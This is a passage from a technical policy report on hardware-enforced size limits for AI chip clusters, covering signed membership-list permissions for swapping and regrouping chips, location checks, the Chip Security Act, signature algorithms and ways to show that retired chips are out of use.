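The leftover chips are idle only if no smaller customer wants them. Even a group with nothing left over can waste capacity when demand changes. For example, if a customer who needs 72 chips takes a group of 96, the other 24 are idle until someone else rents them.

For a regulator, the main drawback of this option is the size of the groups. All 288 chips in the largest group could train one model together at any time, without anyone's approval. That is four times as many chips as in a group of 72. The provider gains this ability permanently, though the customers it is meant to serve may need only 96 chips for a few weeks.

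#### Re-pairing on demand

With re-pairing, the provider can combine one group of 72 chips with 24 from another. A single permission would replace the two old membership lists with a list of 96 and a list of 48. It must reach all 144 chips, or the lists will conflict over the 24 that have moved. The remaining 48 chips stay available to other customers, so the provider loses capacity only while it waits for the signer. When the job ends, a second permission can restore the original groups.

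Regrouping chips for each rental could require many approvals. Assume that 100 customers are renting from the example fleet of 1,000 groups at any time, each using 96 chips for two weeks. If the provider restores the original groups after every rental, the signer receives 5,200 requests a year, or about 14 a day, compared with about ten a day for failed chips. The rental requests also come without a fault report that the signer could check.

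The provider can avoid most of these requests by leaving the larger groups in place. If the next customer also needs 96 chips, the existing list still works, and if they need fewer, the provider can partition the group. Where the limit permits groups of 96, a reasonable compromise is to keep some groups at that size for regular demand and re-pair only when a shift in demand lasts for months. The provider would then make requests when its overall mix of customers changes, not each time a customer arrives or leaves.

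### Moving, selling and repairing chips elsewhere

A whole locked group can be moved without changing its membership list, but the signer may still want to know about the move, because inspectors have to find the chips to check them.

Moving part of a group is more complicated. Suppose 36 of 72 chips go to another site and the owner wants a full group of 72 at both sites. Each half must first remove the 36 absent chips from its list. If the signer added 36 new chips at the new site without this step, the list there would contain 108 chips.

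No published procedure covers moving a locked group's chips between sites, but existing tools could supply most of the evidence. Before departure, the signer would need to know which chips are leaving, which are staying, who owns them, and where and when the departing chips should arrive. Each chip can sign an attestation of its identity while it still has power. It would be safest to close the departing chips' high-speed links at this point and reopen them only after arrival, so that a chip that disappeared on the way would be less useful to whoever had it.

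Chips in transit have no power and cannot answer queries, so the signer cannot tell remotely whether a missing crate is delayed or stolen. Serial numbers, shipping papers and tamper-evident seals can help, but someone has to inspect them in person. The signer can at least set a deadline for the chips to report from the new site and start an investigation if they miss it.

On arrival, each chip can sign a fresh random number to prove that it is the one that left. The signer should leave any missing chip off the new list. Operators normally test the high-speed links before they put a rack into service, and Graphcore strongly recommends a full set of tests before anyone runs applications on a cluster. In its eight-machine example, the tests cover the cables, 156 chip-to-chip links and real traffic, and take more than five minutes. But the chips in a locked group would not open these links until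 they had accepted their new list. The signer would therefore have to approve the list before the operator knew whether every chip had survived the journey, and damage in transit could mean a second request soon after the first.

A chip can be sold without being moved. It keeps the same keys, firmware and location, so attestation cannot show that it has a new owner. The signer needs both parties to confirm the sale, and needs to know who may request changes from then on. Otherwise the seller might still be able to regroup the buyer's chips, or the buyer's repair requests might be refused.

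When a tray goes back to the vendor for repair, its chips will not open high-speed links to the vendor's test equipment because that equipment is not on their list. The vendor could test everything except those links, or the signer could issue a short-lived list that covers only the tray and the test equipment. If the vendor sends back a different tray, the signer can treat the case as an ordinary replacement.

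### What signal delay can show about location

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report on export controls from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability of methods for locating chips. It recommends a central system based on signal delay, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. CSET considers this combination more robust than inventory software, video inspections or having owners mail in chips for examination.

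In a delay check, a server at a known place (CSET calls it a landmark) sends a message to the chip and times the reply. If the message contains a fresh random number and the chip must sign it, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after one millisecond means the chip is at most about 100 kilometres away by fibre. Several landmarks can narrow the area further.

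Indirect cable routes and busy equipment add delay, which makes a chip seem further away than it is. An owner can also add delay, but cannot make a signal travel faster than light. So a quick reply is good evidence that the chip's secret key is nearby, but a slow reply does not prove that the chip has moved. The chip itself could be anywhere if an attacker has extracted the key and put it in a device near the landmark.

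The method is also too imprecise to distinguish reliably between neighbouring data centres. Its accuracy is about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), an article on the trade site Voltgrid News that relays an account of CSET's findings from another outlet, Tech Times. The check also cannot identify who is using a chip, an important gap when customers rent chips remotely.

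For export controls, locating a chip to within 20 miles is often enough, because the main question is which country it is in. A signer for locked groups would need finer detail. If an owner moved 36 chips to the building next door, a delay check would probably detect nothing. The high-speed links between chips could help. In an NVL72 these links do not leave the rack, so chips that identify each other over them are almost certainly in the same rack. A delay check on a few of those chips would give the approximate location of all of them. Confirming the exact building or the owner would still require documents or an inspector.

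CSET expects location checks to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a price it calls feasible but non-trivial. It also warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. Two of its recommendations would suit a re-pairing system well. The first is that a single body be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner. This would avoid a gap in which the seller has stopped reporting and the buyer has not yet started. The second is that a certified third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

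NVIDIA already has such a tool, the free Fleet Intelligence software, which uses server data and communication delays to assess where chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require the software for non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, but it has not given a start date. Voltgrid News, citing Tech Times, adds that the signed reports work only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. That would exclude the H100, so a signer would need other evidence for older chips.

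### The Chip Security Act

US law may soon require some form of tracking. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require exporters to protect advanced chips from illegal diversion. A bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced it in May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025), and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026.

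The bill was close to adoption in early December 2026 but was not yet law. In November it was one of three chip measures that Congress was considering for the annual defence bill, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report of 3 December that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had signalled support for the measures for the first time. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. Bloomberg expected the negotiators to release the full defence bill within days. On the day of Scott's endorsement, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Scott's committee that smugglers were getting computers with NVIDIA chips into China,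 according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

Industry has disputed whether tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts NVIDIA among its members, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had said in private technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this" (12 November, summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). They never put it in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. The company's later decision to require its own tracking software makes Foster's account more plausible, but it does not show that tracking would withstand a determined smuggler.

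The March version of the Chip Security Act leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its definition of a security mechanism, which includes software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. Periodic audits at the buyer's site would qualify, so the department could carry out the law without requiring delay checks. Rehman, who writes as a non-lawyer, objects that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, giving owners time to remove incriminating equipment. A signer who relied on such an audit to confirm that a group was complete could be similarly misled, because an owner could bring missing chips back just for the audit.

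The rule would take effect up to a year after the law passed. It would apply to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country, which would include many of the relocations and sales that a signer would need to follow. It would not cover moves within the United States. The bill is designed to detect diversion, not to limit the size of clusters, so a group could double in size at its approved address without breaking the tracking rule.

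Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs. The licence would cover how owners use chips after delivery, and owners could have to report every move, sale and change of group to keep it.

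## What a re-pairing permission says and how chips carry it out

Whether the cause is a dead chip, a new customer or a move to another site, a new membership list must keep every set of connected chips within the size limit. Chips count as connected if high-speed links join them directly or through other chips, because chips can forward data. Under a limit of 72, a single link between two full groups creates a connected set of 144, although only two chips have a partner outside their own group. Chips cannot all switch to a new list at the same instant, so the limit must also hold while some chips use the old list and others use the new one.

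The closest published protocol is encrypted cluster formation, part of the flexHEG proposal. It sets up connections between chips but has no procedure for replacing one.

### Encrypted cluster formation

Encrypted cluster formation can restrict a cluster through the supply of decryption keys, as O'Gara and colleagues suggest. Petrie and Aarne describe seven steps:

1. The process starts with a declared network graph, a record of which devices will send data to which others, with a unique identifier for each device.
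2. Each guarantee processor reads the graph and lists the devices to which its own chip must send data.
3. It obtains the public keys of those devices, either from an external governance system or from a local table.
4. It generates a random session key, a temporary key for encrypting the chip's outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each approved recipient's public key and sends it to them.
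6. The recipients decrypt the session key with their private keys. They can also check that they have approval to communicate with the sender.
7. They load the session key into their decryption circuits and can then read the sender's data.

In the centrally approved version of step 3, the guarantee processor asks the governance system for permission to send data to the devices on its list. The system replies with an approval certificate and the public keys, and may add limits on bandwidth or time. Whoever runs the governance system therefore learns the configuration of every cluster before work begins. In the decentralized version, the guarantee processor looks up the keys in its own table, which the manufacturer would normally supply. For an international agreement, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the factory publish its own table, so that outsiders can check that the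 tables agree.

A local table of this kind can prove that a partner is a genuine device, but it does not limit the number of partners. Central approval can impose a limit, but it requires a request for every new cluster. The example fleet of 72,000 chips has about 60 interruptions a day, and each restart could require another request. Locked groups could combine the two approaches by having a signer approve a membership list once, which the chips would use as their local table until the group changed. The signer would then handle only about ten requests a day, for replaced chips.

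Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's NVLink connections, NVIDIA's high-speed links, would take about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power. They assume about 50 operations per byte for AES, a standard encryption method, and another 25 to verify that nobody has altered the data. At 900 GB/s, 75 operations per byte come to 6.75 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second, or 3.4 per cent of the 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> that an H100 can perform on 8-bit numbers. Across 72 such chips, that equals the computing power of about two and a half chips. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and dedicated circuits might be more efficient. The added delay should be small, because a chip can do most of the AES calculation before the data arrives. Random authenticity checks on part of the traffic would take far less computing power but would not stop an outside chip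 from reading the data.

AI workloads often send the same data to many chips, so each chip uses one session key for all its recipients. But an attacker who compromises one chip can use the keys stored there to read its partners' transmissions or forge new ones. To expose forgeries, a sender could occasionally use its private key to sign a digest (a short fingerprint) of what it has sent.

The shared keys also complicate re-pairing. A removed chip still holds the session keys of all its former partners, so every remaining chip has to generate a new session key. In a group of 72 where every chip sends to every other, one swap requires 72 × 71 = 5,112 encrypted key messages, which is little work for the hardware.

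The seven steps also include no check that all the chips received the same graph. In the decentralized version, an operator could give different chips different graphs and so create a connected set larger than any single graph shows.

### The contents of a permission

The permission and swap protocol described in the rest of this section combine published parts, but the combination is not itself a published design. They draw on encrypted cluster formation and on methods for updating firmware, where a chip in its owner's hands must likewise accept a genuine new instruction and reject a forged or outdated one. Most of these firmware methods come from Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre processors, including GPUs. According to its specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, it does not have to encrypt data at the full speed of a chip's connections. Caliptra could therefore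 handle identities, signatures and version numbers, while separate circuits encrypted the traffic.

A permission would need seven fields:

| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Old list | Identities of the chips in the group before the change | Shows which chips must leave |
| New list | Identities of all the chips in the group after the change | Replaces the list stored on each chip |
| Version number | A number higher than any these chips have accepted before | Lets chips reject outdated lists |
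| Reason | Failure, regrouping, relocation or sale | Helps auditors look for suspicious patterns |
| Site | The address where the group will operate | Helps inspectors find the chips |
| Expiry time | The moment when the new list stops working unless the signer renews it | Limits the life of a list that nobody has updated |
| Signatures | Approval by the signer and the chips' owner | Proves that the permission is genuine |

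The new list should be complete. An instruction to "add chip 73" would be shorter, but its effect would depend on the list each chip already had. Two chips that had missed different instructions would end up with different lists.

Chips cannot check the reason given in a permission, and they cannot check the site precisely. These fields are for the registry, where an auditor could notice, for example, that one site reports far more failures than others. Chips do have to check the expiry time, so they need a reliable clock. How long a permission lasts depends on how quickly a signer can respond.

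Caliptra requires both the manufacturer and the owner to sign firmware. The same rule for re-pairing permissions would stop the signer from rearranging a group without the owner's consent, and the owner from rearranging it without the signer's. A stricter system could replace the single signer with several bodies and require a set number of them to approve each permission (k-of-n approval).

Each chip should also count the identities on the new list and reject the list if it exceeds a size limit stored in the chip's firmware. A signer could still approve the wrong chips by mistake, but not more chips than the limit allows. Raising the limit would take a firmware update. In Petrie and Aarne's design, different types of update can require approval from different parties, so raising the limit could require wider agreement than replacing a broken chip.

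The permission would be small for a group of 72 chips. If each identity is a 48-byte digest of the chip's public key, two lists of 72 chips take up 6,912 bytes. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* gives signature sizes of 96 bytes for Caliptra's conventional algorithm and 4,627 bytes for its quantum-resistant one. If the signer and the owner each sign with both algorithms, the permission comes to about 16 kilobytes, which fits in the 128-kilobyte buffer through which Caliptra receives commands. A grid of 8,960 TPUs would need 430 kilobytes for each list, so those chips would have to read the permission in pieces.

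### One swap from request to admission

Suppose a group of 72 chips has version 7 of its list. Chip 72 has failed, and the operator wants to replace it with chip 73. The swap could proceed as follows:

1. **Request.** The operator names the two chips and sends the signer the reason, the site and evidence of the fault.
2. **Attestation.** The signer sends a fresh random number to chip 73 and the 71 remaining chips. Each chip signs a reply that contains the number, its identity, its firmware version and the version of its current list. A dead chip 72 cannot confirm its own removal, so the signer needs other evidence that it is out of use.
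3. **Approval.** The signer checks in the registry that chip 73 belongs to no other group, then writes and signs version 8. The owner signs it too.
4. **Delivery.** The operator sends the permission to all the chips over the ordinary network. It needs no encryption, because any alteration would invalidate the signatures.
5. **Checks.** Each chip verifies the signatures, the version number and the length of the new list. It also looks for its own identity on the list.
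6. **Removal.** Each remaining chip closes its high-speed links and deletes its old session keys. It then stores the new list and raises its version counter to 8. If chip 72 still works, it finds itself on the old list but not the new one, and erases its list.
7. **Admission.** Each chip on the new list, including chip 73, generates a session key. It opens a link to a partner only after both have proved their identities and shown that they have the same list.
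8. **Confirmation.** Each chip signs a receipt for version 8, and the signer updates the registry.

The group can keep running on 71 chips until step 6, if its software permits. The operator could schedule the rest of the swap for right after the training job saves its progress.

Caliptra already has a suitable procedure for the attestation in step 2. The manufacturer certifies the chip's permanent identity, and a chain of further certificates links that identity to a digest of the firmware now running. The last key in the chain signs the random number. The certificates also show whether the manufacturer has turned off Caliptra's protection against old firmware. If it has, a signer should treat that as a reason to refuse.

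In step 5 the chip should read its identity from its own hardware, not from the message or the host computer. OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust, does this when it checks firmware. According to OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module*, the chip can combine its hardware identity with the rest of the firmware image before checking the signature. If someone copies an image meant for one chip onto another, the signature no longer matches.

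A well-timed voltage disturbance can sometimes make a chip skip a signature check. Caliptra's specification calls for countermeasures such as making critical decisions more than once, but it does not cover attacks that open the chip's package. A locked group would need a tamper-resistant enclosure to protect against those.

The order of operations within step 6 protects the group if the power fails. A chip that loses power after deleting its keys still has list 7 and can start the step again. If it loses power after storing list 8 but before raising the counter, it has both lists and can continue with list 8. Once the counter reaches 8, the chip no longer accepts list 7. The chip never has working keys for both groups at the same time.

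### When only some chips have the new list

Suppose the chips use a simpler check, where two chips open a link whenever each is on the other's list. Halfway through the swap, 36 of the 71 remaining chips have the new list and 35 have the old one. The 36 accept chip 73, and the 35 still accept chip 72. All 71 are on both lists, so they accept each other. If chip 72 still works, the connected set now has 73 chips, one more than the limit.

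The excess grows if a chip keeps missing updates. After ten swaps, one chip that still had the original list would accept the ten chips that were supposed to have left, while the up-to-date chips would accept the ten replacements, for a total of 82 chips.

Regrouping can cause a much larger excess. In the earlier example of a customer who needs 96 chips, the provider moves 24 chips from one group of 72 to another, under a limit of 96. Suppose 12 of the 24 have accepted their new list and the other 12 still have the old one. The first 12 can connect to their new group, while the others remain connected to the 48 chips they were meant to leave. The two sets of 12 also accept each other, which joins all 144 chips.

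Removing chips before admitting others prevents this. For the single swap, the signer would first issue a list of only the 71 remaining chips and wait until all of them had confirmed it. A second list would admit chip 73. The connected set contains at most the original 72 chips during the first change, and at most the 71 remaining chips and the new one during the second. But one unreachable chip would hold up the whole swap, and each swap would use two version numbers.

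The construction avoids the wait by having chips compare their lists in step 7. Two chips open a link only if each is on the other's list and both lists are identical, which they can check by exchanging signed digests. This guarantees the connected-set rule. A chain of open links joins any two chips in a connected set, and the chips at both ends of each link have the same list, so all the chips in the set have the same list and are on it. Since that list has at most L entries, the set has at most L chips, whatever mixture of versions exists elsewhere.

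With this check, a half-finished swap splits the group. Chip 73 can work with the 36 chips that have the new list, and chip 72 with the 35 that have the old one, but no link joins the two parts. The training job probably stops, so the operator has a reason to finish delivering the new list. A chip that was switched off during several swaps can go straight to the latest list.

Each chip still has to delete its old session keys before admitting chip 73. Otherwise, it could exchange data with both parts and connect them. The guarantee also depends on correct firmware, because a compromised chip could show a different list to each side.

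Removed chips may keep their old list if the permission never reaches them. A chip removed alone would have no partners, but a tray of four could keep working as a small group until the list expired. That would not break the size limit, but the registry would be wrong about where those chips were and what they were doing.

### Reused permissions and restored memory

A valid signature proves that the signer once approved a list, not that the list is still current. The version number prevents an operator from saving the permission for version 7 and sending it again after the swap. Caliptra protects firmware in the same way. Each signed image has a security version number, and the chip will not run an image whose number is below a counter stored in its fuses, even if the signature is valid. Fuses are memory cells that a chip can write only once, so the counter can only increase.

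Restoring an old copy of a chip's memory is a more serious attack. Membership lists would probably be stored in ordinary rewritable memory, which an owner could copy before a swap and write back afterwards. If the version counter were in the same memory, writing the copy back would also restore the counter's old value, and the chip would have no record of the newer list. The counter therefore has to be in fuses or in protected memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Session keys should never be in the copied memory, because the encryption method that Petrie and Aarne propose can leak its key if a chip reuses an encryption counter value with the same key. Restoring an old state could cause this reuse.

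As long as chips compare their lists, a restored list cannot create a group larger than one the signer once approved, but it could bring back a group the signer has since broken up. If a regulator lowered the limit from 96 to 72, for instance, restoring an old list of 96 would bring back a group over the new limit. Restoring old firmware would also be dangerous, because it might contain the higher limit or not compare lists. The firmware and the list therefore each need their own counter.

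Fuses can run out. Caliptra's specification requires each counter to support at least 64 values and expects manufacturers to use them sparingly. CHIPS Alliance's documentation for the start-up code lists 128 bits for the main firmware counter, enough for 128 values if each increase uses one bit. The table applies both sizes to a separate counter for membership lists.

| Pattern of changes | Changes per year | 64 values last | 128 values last |
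|---|---|---|---|
| One service visit a year | 1 | 64 years | 128 years |
| A permission for each failed chip, at 5 per cent a year | 3.6 | 18 years | 36 years |
| Regrouping for every two-week rental, then restoring the group | 52 | 15 months | 2.5 years |

Repairs won't use up the counter, but frequent regrouping could do so well before the chip wears out. Transfers between groups make this worse. If a chip whose counter stands at 40 joins a group at version 8, the new list has to be version 41, and the other chips skip 32 values. To avoid this, the permission could give each chip its own number. A much longer counter would also help, and it might fit in the 4,096 bits of non-secret fuses that the reference design in the *Provisioning Guide* reserves for the manufacturer's own purposes.

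Renewing a list should not use up a version number. The signer can just change the expiry time, because an old renewal is useless once it has expired. Chips should then ignore the expiry time when they compare lists. Otherwise each renewal would split the group until it reached every chip.

A chip could also work without fuses if it sent the signer a fresh random number at each startup and asked for the latest version number, but every restart would then depend on the signer being available. Chips could ask their partners instead. This would expose one restored chip among many current ones, but the check would fail if the owner restored the whole group at once.

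Caliptra also keeps a cumulative record of firmware changes since the chip last powered on. Each new entry is a digest of the previous entry and the latest change, so deleting or reordering a change would alter the final digest. If chips recorded their membership lists in the same way, a signer could find out during attestation that a chip had briefly used an unexpected list. The record disappears when the chip loses power, so it could not replace the counter.

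### Choosing a signature algorithm

A chip may need to check permissions for ten years or more. The manufacturer burns digests of the trusted public keys into fuses, and the first code that checks signatures is in memory that nobody can update. If an attacker learned to forge signatures under the chosen algorithm, every chip that relied on that algorithm alone would accept false lists.

Most current systems use RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography (ECC), which a sufficiently large quantum computer could break. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for replacing them at NIST, the US standards agency. NIST will deprecate RSA and ECC at all approved key sizes after 2030 (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026). *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the federal milestone for new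 digital signatures is 2031 and that the old algorithms lose their approval altogether after 2035. A chip sold in 2027 could easily still be in use then.

Caliptra supports ML-DSA-87, the strongest version of the newer ML-DSA standard. Manufacturers can require firmware to have both an ECC and an ML-DSA signature, and the chip checks both. A forger would then have to break both algorithms. The certificates that prove a chip's identity also have both signatures.

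ML-DSA relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported a new quantum attack on some problems of this type. The attack's running time is quasi-polynomial, so it grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than cryptographers had expected.

Official and expert assessments agree that ML-DSA is still safe to use. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, finds that the attack needs vastly more computation than older methods that are already impractical. Even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the weakest version of ML-DSA. The attack gains its advantage as each structured component of the lattice grows, but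 ML-DSA keeps the components at a fixed size and adds more of them for higher security. Anthropic found no improvement in attacks that use ordinary computers. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organizations to adopt them faster. Eight technology companies had backed faster adoption the day before in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

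These assessments describe the current attack, which CIRG expects to improve in the near future. A chip with only one algorithm in permanent memory cannot switch to another, as a website can within months. Other schemes have already become less secure quickly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme also meant to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no production system, but it shows why a chip's security should not depend on one recent scheme.

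Programming errors are a separate risk. *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs* (2026) examines failures in software for ML-DSA (formerly called Dilithium) and considers whether also signing each message with ECC reduces their impact. This safeguard would be particularly useful in a chip's permanent code, where a bug lasts as long as the chip. Once large quantum computers exist, though, the ECC signature will add no protection.

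Hash-based signatures offer a more independent backup because they rely on hash functions, which also produce digests, rather than on lattices or elliptic curves. OpenTitan combines ECC with a hash-based standard called SLH-DSA. Caliptra offers another hash-based standard, LMS, as an alternative to ML-DSA.

An LMS key can make only a limited number of signatures, because it consists of a tree of one-time keys, and using one of these twice can allow forgery. Caliptra's trees each have 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768, one-time keys, and the manufacturer can have 32 trees, enough for about a million signatures. That is ample for firmware, because one signature covers every chip of the same model. But each permission needs its own signature. With five million chips and 5 per cent replaced each year, one-for-one swaps would need 250,000 signatures a year and use up all the trees in just over four years.

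On present evidence, the best choice for routine permissions is to require both ECC and ML-DSA-87 signatures, with a hash-based key in reserve. This follows CIRG's advice to use the highest security level an application can support, combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and make each scheme replaceable. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) calls this replaceability crypto agility and applies it to hardware and firmware as well as software.

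Caliptra's reference design has room for such a reserve, with 16 slots for digests of the manufacturer's keys. Each slot specifies its own type of post-quantum key, so a manufacturer could apparently fill some slots with ML-DSA keys and others with LMS keys. If ML-DSA weakened, the manufacturer could revoke the affected keys in the field and use an LMS key to sign firmware that checks permissions in a new way. The reserve has to be in place before the chip leaves the factory, because the design lets manufacturers revoke keys later but not add them.

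## How to show that a removed chip is out of use

A re-pairing permission updates the chips that stay in a group but provides little evidence about the chip that left. If the removed chip still works, it can sign a statement that it has left the group and erased its keys. A dead chip cannot sign anything, but neither can a working chip that someone has unplugged, so the permission's signer can establish remotely that a chip works but not that it has stopped working.

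Some failed chips can still reply to a query. For example, a fault in a high-speed link may leave the root of trust running. The signer should therefore query every chip that an operator reports as dead. If a chip doesn't reply, the only immediate evidence is the operator's fault report, and the operator gains a chip if that report is false. Even an honest report may be wrong, because technicians sometimes replace good parts by mistake.

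The rule determines how much more evidence the signer needs. A limit on group size requires only that the retired chip cannot open high-speed links, and the lock ensures this once the old list is gone. The chip could still run a small model by itself. If the rule also limits the total number of chips an operator may use, the signer needs evidence that the chip cannot compute at all or that the operator no longer has it. This evidence is useful even if the rule limits only group size, because an operator with a stock of working retired chips could later break their locks or fraudulently obtain a new list for them.

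### Waiting for the old list to expire

The easiest safeguard is an expiry time on each list. If the signer renews each list every 30 days, a removed chip that never received its new instructions will still have its old list expire within 30 days, wherever the chip is. The example fleet's 1,000 groups would need about 12,000 renewals a year, which software could issue automatically.

Expiry can also apply to the whole chip. CNAS describes operating licences, under which a security module lets a chip work only while it has a current licence key from the manufacturer or a regulator. A retired chip would stop working altogether when its licence ran out, instead of only losing its fast connections. Some commercial hardware already uses licences of this kind.

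But expiry doesn't show whether the chip is broken or where it is, and a new list or licence would make it usable again. Expiry also depends on the chip's clock. If the clock stops when the power is off, an owner can store the chip for a year and still have most of the 30 days left. Petrie and Aarne list accurate timekeeping as a design goal, and the battery they suggest for tamper sensors could also power a clock.

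### Disabling the chip permanently

Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to destroy a chip when someone tampers with it, and a retirement command could trigger the same mechanisms. One uses antifuses, which start as gaps in a circuit and become permanent connections under high voltage. A manufacturer could build thousands or millions of antifuses into a chip that works only when they are in a particular pattern. Connecting them would disable the chip for good, but existing chips don't have them. Charged capacitors, which destroy a chip with a surge of voltage, are easier to retrofit because they need no change to the main chip. A more experimental option is to ignite a reactive material on the chip's surface.

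Disablement would be quick and would need no visit or shipment. But a chip that has destroyed itself completely cannot confirm this, so the signer cannot tell it from an unplugged one. Destroying only the computing circuits would be better, because the root of trust would keep running and could check the antifuses and sign a report. No published design appears to include this feature, and it would not help if the root of trust had also failed. Disablement is therefore better suited to obsolete chips that still work when the owner retires them than to chips that fail without warning.

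Destroying a chip also rules out repair. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, or roughly $31,000 each. One firm in Shenzhen repairs GPUs for $1,400 to $2,800, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). Owners would therefore have good reason to resist a rule requiring them to destroy every faulty chip.

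### Sending the chip back to its manufacturer

Manufacturers already collect failed hardware under warranty. Under one of its support services, NVIDIA requires customers to ship the old equipment within ten days of receiving the replacement. The manufacturer can test the old chip, open it and compare it with production records, so its confirmation of receipt is strong evidence that the operator no longer has the chip. Returns add little cost because many of them would happen anyway, but the evidence may take weeks to arrive.

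US export law has a similar requirement. *License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets exporters send replacement parts abroad if the old part is destroyed or promptly returned. The rule does not set a number of days for the return.

Commercial return terms can be too lenient for a signer. Under NVIDIA's *Enterprise Solution Support*, a customer who has not met the return conditions for networking hardware after ten days counts as having bought the replacement. The supplier loses nothing, but if the same terms applied to accelerators, an operator could pay to keep both chips. The signer would have to treat a late return as a missing chip, even if the operator had paid for the replacement.

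Other rules can also delay or prevent a return. The draft treaty requires approval and 14 days' notice before anyone transfers AI chips. That notice period is longer than NVIDIA's ten-day deadline, so returns would need a standing approval or a shorter notice period. BNN Bloomberg reports that NVIDIA cannot legally repair or replace restricted products in China, so their owners cannot use its official returns process.

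Some owners refuse to return hardware because it may hold confidential data. For this reason, NVIDIA offers a media retention service that lets customers of designated systems keep eligible failed components. A GPU's main memory normally loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but an owner with classified data or valuable model parameters may not want to rely on that. Other parts on the same board may also store data permanently. These owners need a way to prove that a chip is out of use without letting it leave the site.

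### Destroying or sealing the chip on site

Under the draft treaty, broken, defective and surplus chips count as functional until an international technical body has coordinated the certification of their destruction. Owners may not destroy chips without oversight, or salvage or resell components without permission. The owner, who has the chip, therefore bears the burden of any delay. The draft leaves the method of destruction to a future annex.

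An inspector could identify the chip, watch someone crush or shred the processor and its memory, and sign a certificate. Making a separate visit for each of the example fleet's 3,600 failures a year would be wasteful. If an inspector visited each site once a month and dealt with all its failed chips together, a failed chip would wait about 15 days on average.

The weak point in showing that a removed chip is out of use is identifying the chip. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a March 2026 press release from federal prosecutors in New York, alleges that smugglers showed auditors thousands of dummy servers after shipping the real ones to China. Before a government inspection, two of the people involved allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies. These are allegations, but they show why labels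 and a visual count are weak evidence.

An inspector who opened the package would recognize an empty dummy, but might not recognize a substitute chip of the same model that had failed elsewhere. An owner could buy failed chips, have them destroyed under the identities of working chips, and keep the working ones. One remedy would be to put each chip in a tamper-evident enclosure and record the enclosure's unique physical features while the chip can still prove its identity with a cryptographic signature. If the chip later failed, the inspector could check its enclosure against that record. Nobody appears to have published or tested such a procedure for AI chips.

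Sealed storage avoids both the journey and the destruction. The operator could put a failed chip in a container in view of a camera, apply a numbered tamper-evident seal and report it the same day. An inspector would check the seal and the chip's identity on the next visit. AI chips need racks, cooling and networking to run, so it is easy to show that stored chips are idle. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of stacking them on a table.

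Storage is cheap at first, but someone has to keep checking the seals for as long as the chips could still be useful. A broken seal puts the chip's status in doubt again. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, though they think it would be hard to tamper with a large share of a data centre's chips undetected. Storage works best as a temporary measure, for example while a chip with confidential data awaits witnessed destruction.

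### Chips that come back from repair

A failed chip may be repaired and used again. BNN Bloomberg describes about a dozen Chinese companies that repair NVIDIA's AI chips without NVIDIA's support. One handles up to 500 chips a month and has a test room for 256 servers. The example fleet would retire about 300 chips a month, so this one firm could handle them all. However, nobody has published the share of failed chips that technicians can repair.

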